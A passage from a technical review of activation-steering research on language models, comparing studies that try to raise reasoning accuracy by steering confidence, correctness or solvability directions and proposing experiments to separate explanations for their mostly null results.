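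Liu also erased ten random directions on 300 of the questions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average and fell by 2.0 points in the worst case. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on the same questions. Even if the overthinking direction were no different from the random ones, it would produce the largest drop of the eleven about one time in eleven.

Random directions are also a weak comparison for erasure. Erasing a random direction removes almost nothing, because so little of a hidden state lies along it, whereas erasing a difference of means can remove much more. A fairer control would erase a direction that accounts for as much of the hidden state but has nothing to do with mistakes, such as the difference in means between cardiology and dermatology questions.

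Even if the harm is specific to this direction, it has two possible explanations, which Liu acknowledges. The failure signal may share a direction with the reasoning, or the model may need the signal itself to reason correctly. In both cases, the direction affects the model's answers, rather than only being readable from the hidden states.

### Choosing when and how to push

A gate can raise accuracy only if its probe's output predicts where steering would help. Liu found almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's output for a question and the effect of steering on that question. Liu reports this result only briefly and doesn't give the number of questions. The p-value of 0.97 suggests a few hundred, and with that many, the result would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.1 in either direction.

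Liu also tested a gate that allowed steering only when a probe estimated that the model was unlikely to be correct. On 300 questions, steering without the gate lowered accuracy by 8.0 points. With four versions of the gate, accuracy changed by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. However, the gate was hardly selective. Liu had trained the probe on finished responses, and in the middle of a response the probe gave the model less than a 50% chance of being correct at 93% of tokens.

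The one gain came from a small neural network that calculates a separate adjustment for each hidden state. Liu trained it to move the hidden states of overthinking failures towards the average for right answers, while leaving those for right answers almost unchanged. On the 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). Steering corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the unsteered model scored 68.9% in another comparison where Liu prepared the prompts slightly differently.

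In their 3-million-parameter model for number puzzles, Nwadike and colleagues also found a correctness signal that probes could read but that didn't help with steering. By the end of an attempt, the probes could tell right from wrong final answers with an AUC of about 0.94, much better than Liu's. For steering, the researchers tried probe weights, differences of means, and a vector optimised directly to make a valid final answer more probable. The optimised vector corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 3.

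### Vectors trained by trial and error

Other researchers let the model's own results determine the vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), a model learns one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with the current vectors added at every layer.
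2. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

Training leaves the model's original weights unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, it adjusts only about 131,000 numbers (32 × 4,096). The table compares the results with training all the weights in the same way. The researchers trained and tested on separate problems from the same collection, and averaged the results of eight attempts at each test problem.

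| Model | GSM8K: untrained | Vectors | All weights | MATH: untrained | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The largest gains overstate the improvement in reasoning, because a model not trained to follow instructions may solve a problem and still score zero for not putting its answer in a box. The Instruct version of Llama is a better test, and it gained 21 points on GSM8K and 18 on MATH. Vectors trained on GSM8K also raised its MATH score, to 48.5%, so they didn't just capture the style of one dataset.

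*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), helps explain where such gains come from. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to university level.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, words sampled at random | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always the most probable word | 24.8% | 21.5% |
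| Trained vectors at all layers, sampled | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained, sampled | 43.8% | 26.4% |

With random sampling, the vectors raised Qwen's score by 28.6 points and Llama's by 14.1. But the untrained models also improved when they always chose the most probable word, by 10.5 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama. Vectors that make a model's choice of words less random can therefore raise its score without improving its reasoning. Llama gained only 4.3 points compared with the untrained model's best score.

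Part of the effect can also come from a single word. A vector trained only for Qwen's last layer raised the model's score to 29.4%, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the prompt without steering raised the score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The word probably starts the model on a sentence such as "To solve this problem, we need to", which leads into a worked solution. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

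Adding "To" helped about as much when the model always chose the most probable word, so combining the two should bring the untrained Qwen to roughly 35%. With vectors added at all layers, Qwen still scored 7 or 8 points higher. This difference is the best evidence in these studies that added vectors can do more than tidy up a model's output, though it is far smaller than the initial 28.6 points.

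A single vector in the middle of the network did nearly as well as vectors at every layer, bringing Qwen to 40.1% at layer 16. Adding a fixed vector at one layer can therefore raise a reasoning score substantially, so the form of Liu's intervention can't by itself explain why it produced no gain.

### Vectors from different kinds of problems

Researchers have also raised scores with vectors that required neither training nor a comparison of right and wrong answers. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states for questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, with those for questions that call for memory, such as the capital of a country. GPT-4o sorted the exam questions in MMLU-Pro into the two types. The researchers calculated the difference between the mean hidden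 states of the two types at the last token of the question, then used it to steer the model towards "reasoning" on reasoning questions and towards "memory" on the others.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

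The gains are large on MMLU-Pro in three of the models but small on GSM8K, except in Llama. The strongest evidence that the direction matters is that all four models did better on GSM8K, and on a version of it with altered numbers, as the push towards reasoning grew, and better on the memory questions as the push towards memory grew.

The researchers needed to know the type of question to choose the sign of the push. They also tuned its strength for each task, which favours gains over losses because a strength close to zero leaves the model almost unchanged. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the push may also have helped them give a usable answer. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises a related concern in its title. Hong and colleagues counter that their direction separates reasoning from memory questions across subjects, languages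 and question formats.

In one experiment, they steered Llama on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and whose hidden states seemed to be on the wrong side of the boundary between reasoning and memory. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but it could not have fallen, because the model had got all of these questions wrong. The test therefore doesn't measure how many right answers the steering would make wrong. That number matters because Liu's steering corrected 32% of wrong answers but spoiled enough right ones to have no net benefit.

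Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for reasoning features. GPT-4.1 wrote two solutions to each of 100 problems, one in words and one in symbols. The researchers ranked features by how much their activations differed between the two, then strengthened one of the top features while the model solved new problems. Scores rose by 1.1 to 4.8 points in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models and four sets of mathematics problems.

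These gains are less certain than the number of successes suggests. The researchers used 300 GSM8K problems to choose features and strengths, and seem to have reported the scores on those same problems. The largest gain on them was 3 points, or nine more correct answers. The researchers also took the 100 problems they used to find features from one of the four test sets. Without a random feature of the same strength for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from trying many settings.

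*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a probe that distinguishes successful from failed reasoning to select individual neurons, and proposes steering them to make answers more reliable. On AIME problems, successful and failed attempts moved apart along the probe's direction in the middle and later stages of the reasoning. If steering these neurons reliably raises accuracy, the problem with Liu's vectors may be how they use the correctness signal rather than the signal itself.

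### Why the successes and failures can coexist

Liu and the two studies of trained vectors all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their results for this model are the easiest to compare. Liu's vectors did not raise its score on medical questions, but trained vectors raised its score on mathematics. Added vectors can therefore raise this model's score, and Liu's result is specific to the vectors and task Liu used.

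A difference of means describes how finished right answers differ from finished wrong ones. Some of that difference may be a consequence of getting the answer right, and steering with that part wouldn't make the model answer correctly. Reinforcement learning keeps changes to the vector that lead to more correct answers, even if the resulting vector looks nothing like the difference between right and wrong attempts.

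Nwadike and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since they also chose their optimised vector for its effect. But they optimised it to raise the probability of a given correct answer, not to earn a reward for solutions the model wrote itself. Their model had also been trained only on this puzzle. If added vectors mostly bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't use, as the studies of trained vectors suggest, a model trained on a single task may have few unused abilities to bring out.

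The tasks differ too. Much of the gain in mathematics came from less random wording and a better opening word. Liu's model was already told to think step by step and wrote with little randomness, so neither improvement was available. To separate the effects of the method and the task, researchers could train a vector by reinforcement learning on Liu's medical questions. If it raised accuracy above 65%, they could measure how similar it is to the overthinking vector.

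### Whether trained vectors change confidence

Trained vectors might raise accuracy partly by changing the model's confidence. If so, confidence would affect reasoning, and earlier experiments would have missed the effect because they used the wrong vectors. The two studies of trained vectors don't compare them with a confidence direction, so whether they work this way is still unknown.

Nwadike and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They measured how much of their optimised vector lay in the plane spanned by the probe weights and the difference of means for correctness. In the residual stream, the overlap was close to that of a random vector, though it was higher in a few attention heads. A vector optimised for right answers can therefore overlap very little with the directions that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But this vector didn't improve the model's answers,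 and neither it nor the other two directions represent confidence.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues looked for the words whose output directions were most similar to each vector they trained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 17, these included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". The researchers take this as a sign that the model checks its steps, but the words could also reflect greater certainty. They are only a small hint, since word lists from the middle of a network are hard to interpret because many layers still have to process the hidden state.

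Researchers could easily run this comparison in one of these models by making a confidence vector with Cheng and colleagues' method and computing its cosine similarity with the trained vector at the same layer. Unrelated vectors would have a similarity so close to zero that even 0.1 would stand out.

Researchers could then remove the part of the trained vector that lies along the confidence direction and test the model again. If accuracy stayed as high, the gain wouldn't depend on that direction. If much of the gain disappeared, and removing an equally large part along some other direction didn't lower accuracy, confidence would be a plausible cause. They should also ask the model to rate its confidence in its answers with and without the trained vector, since a vector can change confidence without pointing along the direction used to steer it.

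## Why a changed belief may leave accuracy unchanged

Sanyal and colleagues attribute their null result to the geometry of the model's hidden states. In their account, an "assessor" judges the problem, and a simpler "executor" then solves it without using that judgement. At least five other explanations could also account for little or no change in accuracy. Several could be right at once, because researchers have steered different signals in different models and at different tokens.

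### An assessor and an executor

Sanyal and colleagues compared hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with hidden states from inside its solutions. They wanted to know how many dimensions each set occupies. They first found the principal components of each set, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. They then computed the participation ratio:

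PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a set of states that varied along only one direction would give 1. The ratio counts dimensions but gives less weight to those along which the states hardly vary.

| Hidden states | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
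| End of the prompt, "confident" | 33.6 |
| End of the prompt, "unconfident" | 44.4 |
| During successful solutions | 16.0 |
| During failed solutions | 17.9 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a push along one direction of the larger space is too small to change the narrow path the solution will take. They call the gap an "order-of-magnitude difference", but the ratios at the end of the prompt are only about two to three times the others.

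The hidden state at the end of the prompt can influence the solution even if the two differ in dimension. Suppose this state consists of 40 numbers that vary independently with equal variance, and the solution depends only on their sum. The participation ratio is 40 before the solution and 1 during it, yet a push on any of the 40 numbers changes the solution. If the solution depended on only one of the numbers, the ratios would still be 40 and 1, but pushes on the other 39 would have no effect. So we can't tell from the ratios whether the solution uses the belief.

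The comparison also confounds belief with token position. The prompt-end states come from the same point in hundreds of problems, while the other states come from the middle of solutions, where the model is producing numbers, symbols and stock phrases. The two sets could differ in dimension even if the model never assessed its chances. Researchers could check this by asking the model to copy sentences, a task with almost nothing to assess. If the participation ratio fell just as much when the model began to write, the fall wouldn't be evidence that the model assesses its chances.

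Sanyal and colleagues also tracked the change token by token. They measured how well a hidden state h fits a set of principal components B:

fit = ‖proj_B(h)‖²/‖h‖²

The fit of a state to a set of components is the share of the state's squared length that lies within the space those components span. For example, the state (3, 4) has a fit of 9/25 = 0.36 to the first axis. The fit to the prompt-end components was high throughout the prompt and dropped at the first token of the solution, where the fit to the solution components rose to nearly 1.

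They interpret this as the moment when the model switches from assessing to executing. But components should fit well on the type of token they were computed from, whether prompt or solution. The formula also uses the whole hidden state without subtracting the average, so a large component common to all solution tokens could produce much of the near-perfect fit.

Their evidence that "solved" and "unsolved" beliefs are separate geometric objects has similar problems. They found almost no similarity between the two groups using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same examples. But the two groups contain different problems with no natural way to pair them, so a low score would be likely however the model represents belief. They also report distinct clusters in two-dimensional plots, but if the groups were as separate in the full hidden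 states, the probe should have classified far more than 74% of problems correctly.

The geometric account predicts that small pushes on the prompt-end state will not change the solution, whatever their direction, which is a broader claim than the solvability experiment tested. But Hasanov and colleagues changed how often a model abstained on mathematics problems by steering only prompt tokens. Abstaining might count as assessment rather than execution, but then the account no longer has a clear boundary between the two. The trained vectors that raised mathematics scores fit the account better, because they acted throughout the solution. Liu's vectors also acted throughout the solution, but they did not raise accuracy.

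### A signal that later layers ignore

A hard problem could leave many traces in the hidden states, such as signs of rare terms or an unusual structure. A probe can use these traces to predict failure even if the model's later layers never use them. Steering along the probe's weights would then change only the probe's output.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa reports that a trained probe could tell the answers to simple prompts apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers did not change the model's next word. Billa also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to the hidden state at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. How often the right word already ranked first under the logit lens was a better guide to where steering works than the probe's accuracy.

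The reason it works is that the output step is nearly linear. If W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for every word, then

W(h + αd) = Wh + αWd

so steering along d adds α·Wd to the scores. Suppose that Wd is 2 points higher for "Paris" than for "London". With α = 1, steering multiplies the odds of "Paris" relative to "London" by e², or about 7.4. If Wd favours neither word, steering does not affect the choice between them. This calculation leaves out the model's rescaling of the hidden state and everything that the later layers do, so it is most accurate near the end of the network.

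Billa distinguishes three situations:

- The model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, so no method of steering can work.
- The concept is present, but not in a form that the output step can use. Adding a difference of means fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- The concept is in a form that the output step can use, and adding a difference of means works.

In one demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". When steered at layer 22 of 26, Gemma 2 2B completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, where the logit lens never found the right word, had no effect.

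Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the best logit-lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. Some of this correlation comes from concepts for which both were close to zero. Without them, it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The tests also covered only tasks with one-word answers.

The clearest effects of steering in earlier sections also involve one word: the digit for abstaining, the "un" of "unanswerable", or a "Wait" after a candidate answer. A steering vector can control whether the model writes such a word by adding to the word's score, but it can't make a long solution correct that way.

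The by-product explanation fits the solvability experiment well. It predicts that the probe's output will flip and that accuracy will stay the same in both directions. The flip is guaranteed because the push follows the probe's own weights. The explanation also fits the unchanged abstention rates in Gemma and Llama, but it doesn't fit the results for the confidence vector of Cheng and colleagues, which changed stated confidence and backtracking.

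This explanation also fits Liu's results poorly. Liu applied Billa's method to the overthinking direction and found that the words it favoured made no sense together at any layer. Telling right answers from wrong ones through the output step was 58.6% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the probe. By Billa's criterion, steering should have little effect. Yet when Liu examined the full responses in three steering conditions, 38 to 56% of the answers had changed. The later layers evidently responded to the added vectors, but this did not improve the answers.

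### Hidden states that no prompt produces

A confidence signal could affect accuracy in ordinary use even if steering it does not. When a model processes an easy problem, many features of its hidden state change together. Steering changes the state along only one direction, so later layers may not process it as they would the state produced by an easy problem.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, if a model's initial weights are random, a steered hidden state has probability zero of matching one that a prompt can produce. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so we could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. The hidden states they produce at a given layer are therefore separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost never gives another, just as adding 0.3 to a whole number never gives another whole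 number.

The theorem covers difference-of-means vectors. It also covers a vector built to turn one prompt's hidden state into another's at a chosen token, because the two states will differ again at the next token. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Real models round their numbers, but Mishra and colleagues found no matches in a heavily rounded model either.

The theorem can't explain why steering fails to raise accuracy, because it applies equally to steering that works, such as steering towards or away from refusal, and to steering too weak to have any effect. It also doesn't establish whether a steered state is close to a natural one, which matters more than whether the two match exactly.

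Their experiments give better evidence about how close steered hidden states stay to natural ones. In three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they steered the hidden states and then searched, token by token, for the prompt whose natural states were closest. In most cases they recovered the original prompt exactly, even after strong steering. If steering for solvability has the same effect, the steered state of a hard problem is still closer to that problem's natural state than to an easy problem's. A probe can then predict success even though most of the hidden state still represents a problem the model can't solve.

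Different hidden states can also lead to similar behaviour. In one experiment, putting 32 or 64 examples of harmful replies in the prompt made a model more likely to answer harmful requests, as steering did. But as the number of examples grew, the model's hidden states moved further from those produced by steering. Raising a model's confidence with a prompt might therefore affect accuracy differently from raising it with a vector, even if the model's stated confidence is the same in both cases.

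### A signal entangled with the reasoning

Liu suggests that the confidence signal is entangled with the reasoning. If so, steering should change many answers, correcting about as many as it makes wrong, and stronger steering should do more harm.

Liu's main result fits the first two predictions, but random variation between attempts produces the same balance. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right, then between two ordinary attempts, on average, 21% of its answers change from wrong to right and 21% from right to wrong. If steering only causes the model to make a fresh attempt at each question, it will appear to help and harm equally. Liu doesn't report how many answers change between two unsteered runs, which would show how much of the effect is ordinary variation.

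Other results look more like damage than a fresh attempt. In some of Liu's set-ups, mistakes outnumbered corrections by at least 2 to 1, and one answer option came to account for 33 to 52% of all answers. Steering that favours one option regardless of the question isn't correcting the reasoning. Accuracy also fell when Liu erased the overthinking direction, which fits entanglement but could have other explanations.

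Entanglement is a poor explanation of the solvability result. On Math-Hard, 8.4% of the unsteered answers were right. A push towards "solved" could have helped and harmed at once without changing accuracy only if it spoiled right answers at about 11 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. In the reverse test, 91.3% of the answers were right, so a push towards "unsolved" would have to correct wrong answers at about 10 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Two different pushes are unlikely to have each balanced these effects to within 0.2 points in four domains. Either few answers changed or the changes were ordinary variation.

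A fixed vector can also fail without any entanglement, because it moves every hidden state by the same amount. Suppose right answers have an average reading of 1 and two mistakes have readings of −3 and 3, which average 0. Adding 1 to both mistakes raises their average to 1, but their readings are now −2 and 4, so the first has moved closer to the right answers' average while the second has moved further from it.

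Liu's data resemble this example. The spread within each group of answers was two to four times the distance between the group averages. Even when Liu shifted the overthinking failures by the true difference between the averages, only 58% moved closer to the right answers. The small neural network avoided this problem by calculating a separate adjustment for each hidden state, which may be why it produced Liu's only significant gain.

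### Confidence that controls choices, not steps

Confidence may affect what a model does with its reasoning without improving the reasoning itself. If so, steering confidence should change how often the model abstains and how long it reasons, but not how accurate it is when it has to answer after a fixed amount of reasoning.

Most of the positive results fit the idea that a changed belief may leave accuracy unchanged, including the changes in how often Gemma answered and how long the reasoning models continued after a candidate answer.

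A prompting experiment also suggests that extra checking doesn't always help. When Liu told Llama to criticise and revise its own answers, accuracy on the medical questions fell from 68.9% to 63.0%, because the model corrected 133 wrong answers but changed 208 correct ones to wrong. If doubt mainly makes a model revise more often, it can lower accuracy even on questions the model could have answered correctly.

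Prompts can also change what a model is about to say more than what it seems to recognise. Xiros and colleagues found this pattern when they hinted to Gemma that a problem had no solution, and it recurred in all seven of their models. On 27 to 55% of the unsolvable problems, the hint flipped the verbalization probe's classification but not the knowledge probe's. On 8 to 13%, it flipped only the knowledge probe's. The hint therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing whether the model stated its doubts.

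Olmo's loss of accuracy under steering from the first token is harder to explain this way, because most of it seems to arise before the model proposes an answer. Confidence may have made the model skip a check partway through or settle on a method too soon. Those are also choices, but they affect the quality of the solution. If the explanation includes them, it no longer rules out an effect on reasoning. To keep it testable, researchers should count only decisions to answer, stop or return to a finished answer.

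It is unclear whether this explanation applies to the solvability experiment. If the push had changed how readily the model continued, the length of its solutions should have changed even though its accuracy did not. Sanyal and colleagues don't report solution lengths, but they could measure them without rerunning the models if they kept the solutions.

### A push that fades or meets resistance

In the solvability experiment, the effect of steering one token may have faded before it could matter, or the rest of the prompt may have outweighed it. Some of the original signal did remain in the rest of the prompt. Sanyal and colleagues could predict the outcome for 65.1% of problems from the hidden state halfway through the prompt, compared with 74.4% at the last token. Guessing gives 50%, so more than 60% of the probe's advantage over guessing was available at a token they did not steer.

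Steering the model only briefly could explain this null result, but not all the null results. Cheng and colleagues steered every new token and still found no gain in accuracy, and Liu also applied steering vectors while the model was generating text.

The model might also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every generated token towards something irrelevant. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The second attempt was much better but still contained a reference to optics.

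When steered, Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses, and it both restarted and improved in 3.8% of responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1%. No unsteered response contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts.

The model can notice a mistake from its own text without detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and improved its answer in about 95% of those. Under steering, it restarted in 2 to 3% of comparable cases and improved its answer in about half of those. Steering therefore made the model less likely to notice the mistake and less able to fix it.

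The researchers then tested whether having on-topic text to continue was enough to keep the steered model on topic. The model scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 when it continued on-topic text written without steering, and 54.5 in the text that followed its own corrections. They conclude that about half of the recovery comes from having recent on-topic text to follow, and the rest from something else. But they used only episodes in which the correction had succeeded, which would raise the last score regardless of what caused the recovery.

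This kind of resistance probably doesn't explain the results on confidence. It is rare even in the largest model, and most of the belief experiments used models closer in size to those that almost never recovered. It also depends on a visible mistake, but a model steered towards confidence stays on the subject, so the text shows no sign of a problem. McKenzie and colleagues did not test honesty steering and left it as an open question.

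A model could also compensate silently, which a count of explicit restarts would miss. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which later layers made up for a disabled layer. But Hu and colleagues found that small changes usually grew as they passed through the layers. To look for silent compensation, researchers could steer a belief at one token and track a probe's reading over the next hundred tokens. If the reading steadily returned to its unsteered level, either the effect of steering had faded or the model had compensated for it. If the reading stayed high and accuracy still didn't change, neither could explain the unchanged accuracy.

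### A skill the model doesn't have

Steering a model towards the belief that it will succeed should not change its accuracy on problems beyond its ability, even if the model uses that belief. This is a simple explanation for the result of the main solvability test, in which the models failed most of the problems without steering.

It doesn't explain the reverse test, which used problems the models could solve. It also doesn't explain the lack of a net gain on Liu's medical questions or on those Olmo answered inconsistently, since the models got most or all of these right in at least some attempts.

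The model's skill still limits what any intervention can do. Liu labels a question as overthinking only if at least six of the model's ten answers are right, so the most common answer to these questions is always right. On the other questions that the model got wrong, taking the most common answer corrected only 18.6%.

Researchers could blame any null result on missing skill unless they have a practical definition of it. They could let the model try each problem 100 times without steering. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers could set aside the problems with no successes before steering, since each very likely has a success rate below 3%. On the remaining problems, they could no longer blame a null result on missing skill.

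### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four tests would separate these explanations. They all use one model and problems that it solves in some attempts but not in others.

- **Test A** takes a vector that reliably changes the model's answers when researchers add it at every token, and adds it only at the last token of the prompt.
- **Test B** steers every token towards confidence, keeps the length of the reasoning fixed, and counts how many answers change in each direction. Two unsteered runs show how many changes to expect by chance.
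- **Test C** uses the same steering but lets the model decide when to stop, and measures the length of its reasoning.
- **Test D** compares accuracy with and without the steering in Test B.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The predictions for a brief push and for missing skill assume that confidence helps when it lasts long enough and the model has the skill. The last row gives the closest existing result.

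| Explanation | A: one-token control | B: changed answers | C: length of reasoning | D: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor and executor | no effect | as by chance | unchanged | unchanged |
| Ignored by-product | works | as by chance | unchanged | unchanged |
| Entangled signal | works | more, in both directions | may change | unchanged or lower |
| Controls choices only | works | as by chance | changes | unchanged |
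| Push too brief or undone | no effect | more, mostly corrections | may change | higher |
| Missing skill | works | more, mostly corrections | may change | higher |
| Closest existing result | Lavi and colleagues: one token changed short replies | Liu: many changes, no count of chance changes | Cheng and colleagues: length changed | none with length held fixed |

The next table marks the test that best separates each pair.

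| | Assessor and executor | Ignored by-product | Entangled signal | Controls choices only | Push too brief or undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignored by-product** | A | | | | |
| **Entangled signal** | B | B | | | |
| **Controls choices only** | C | C | B | | |
| **Push too brief or undone** | D | D | D | D | |
| **Missing skill** | D | D | D | D | A |
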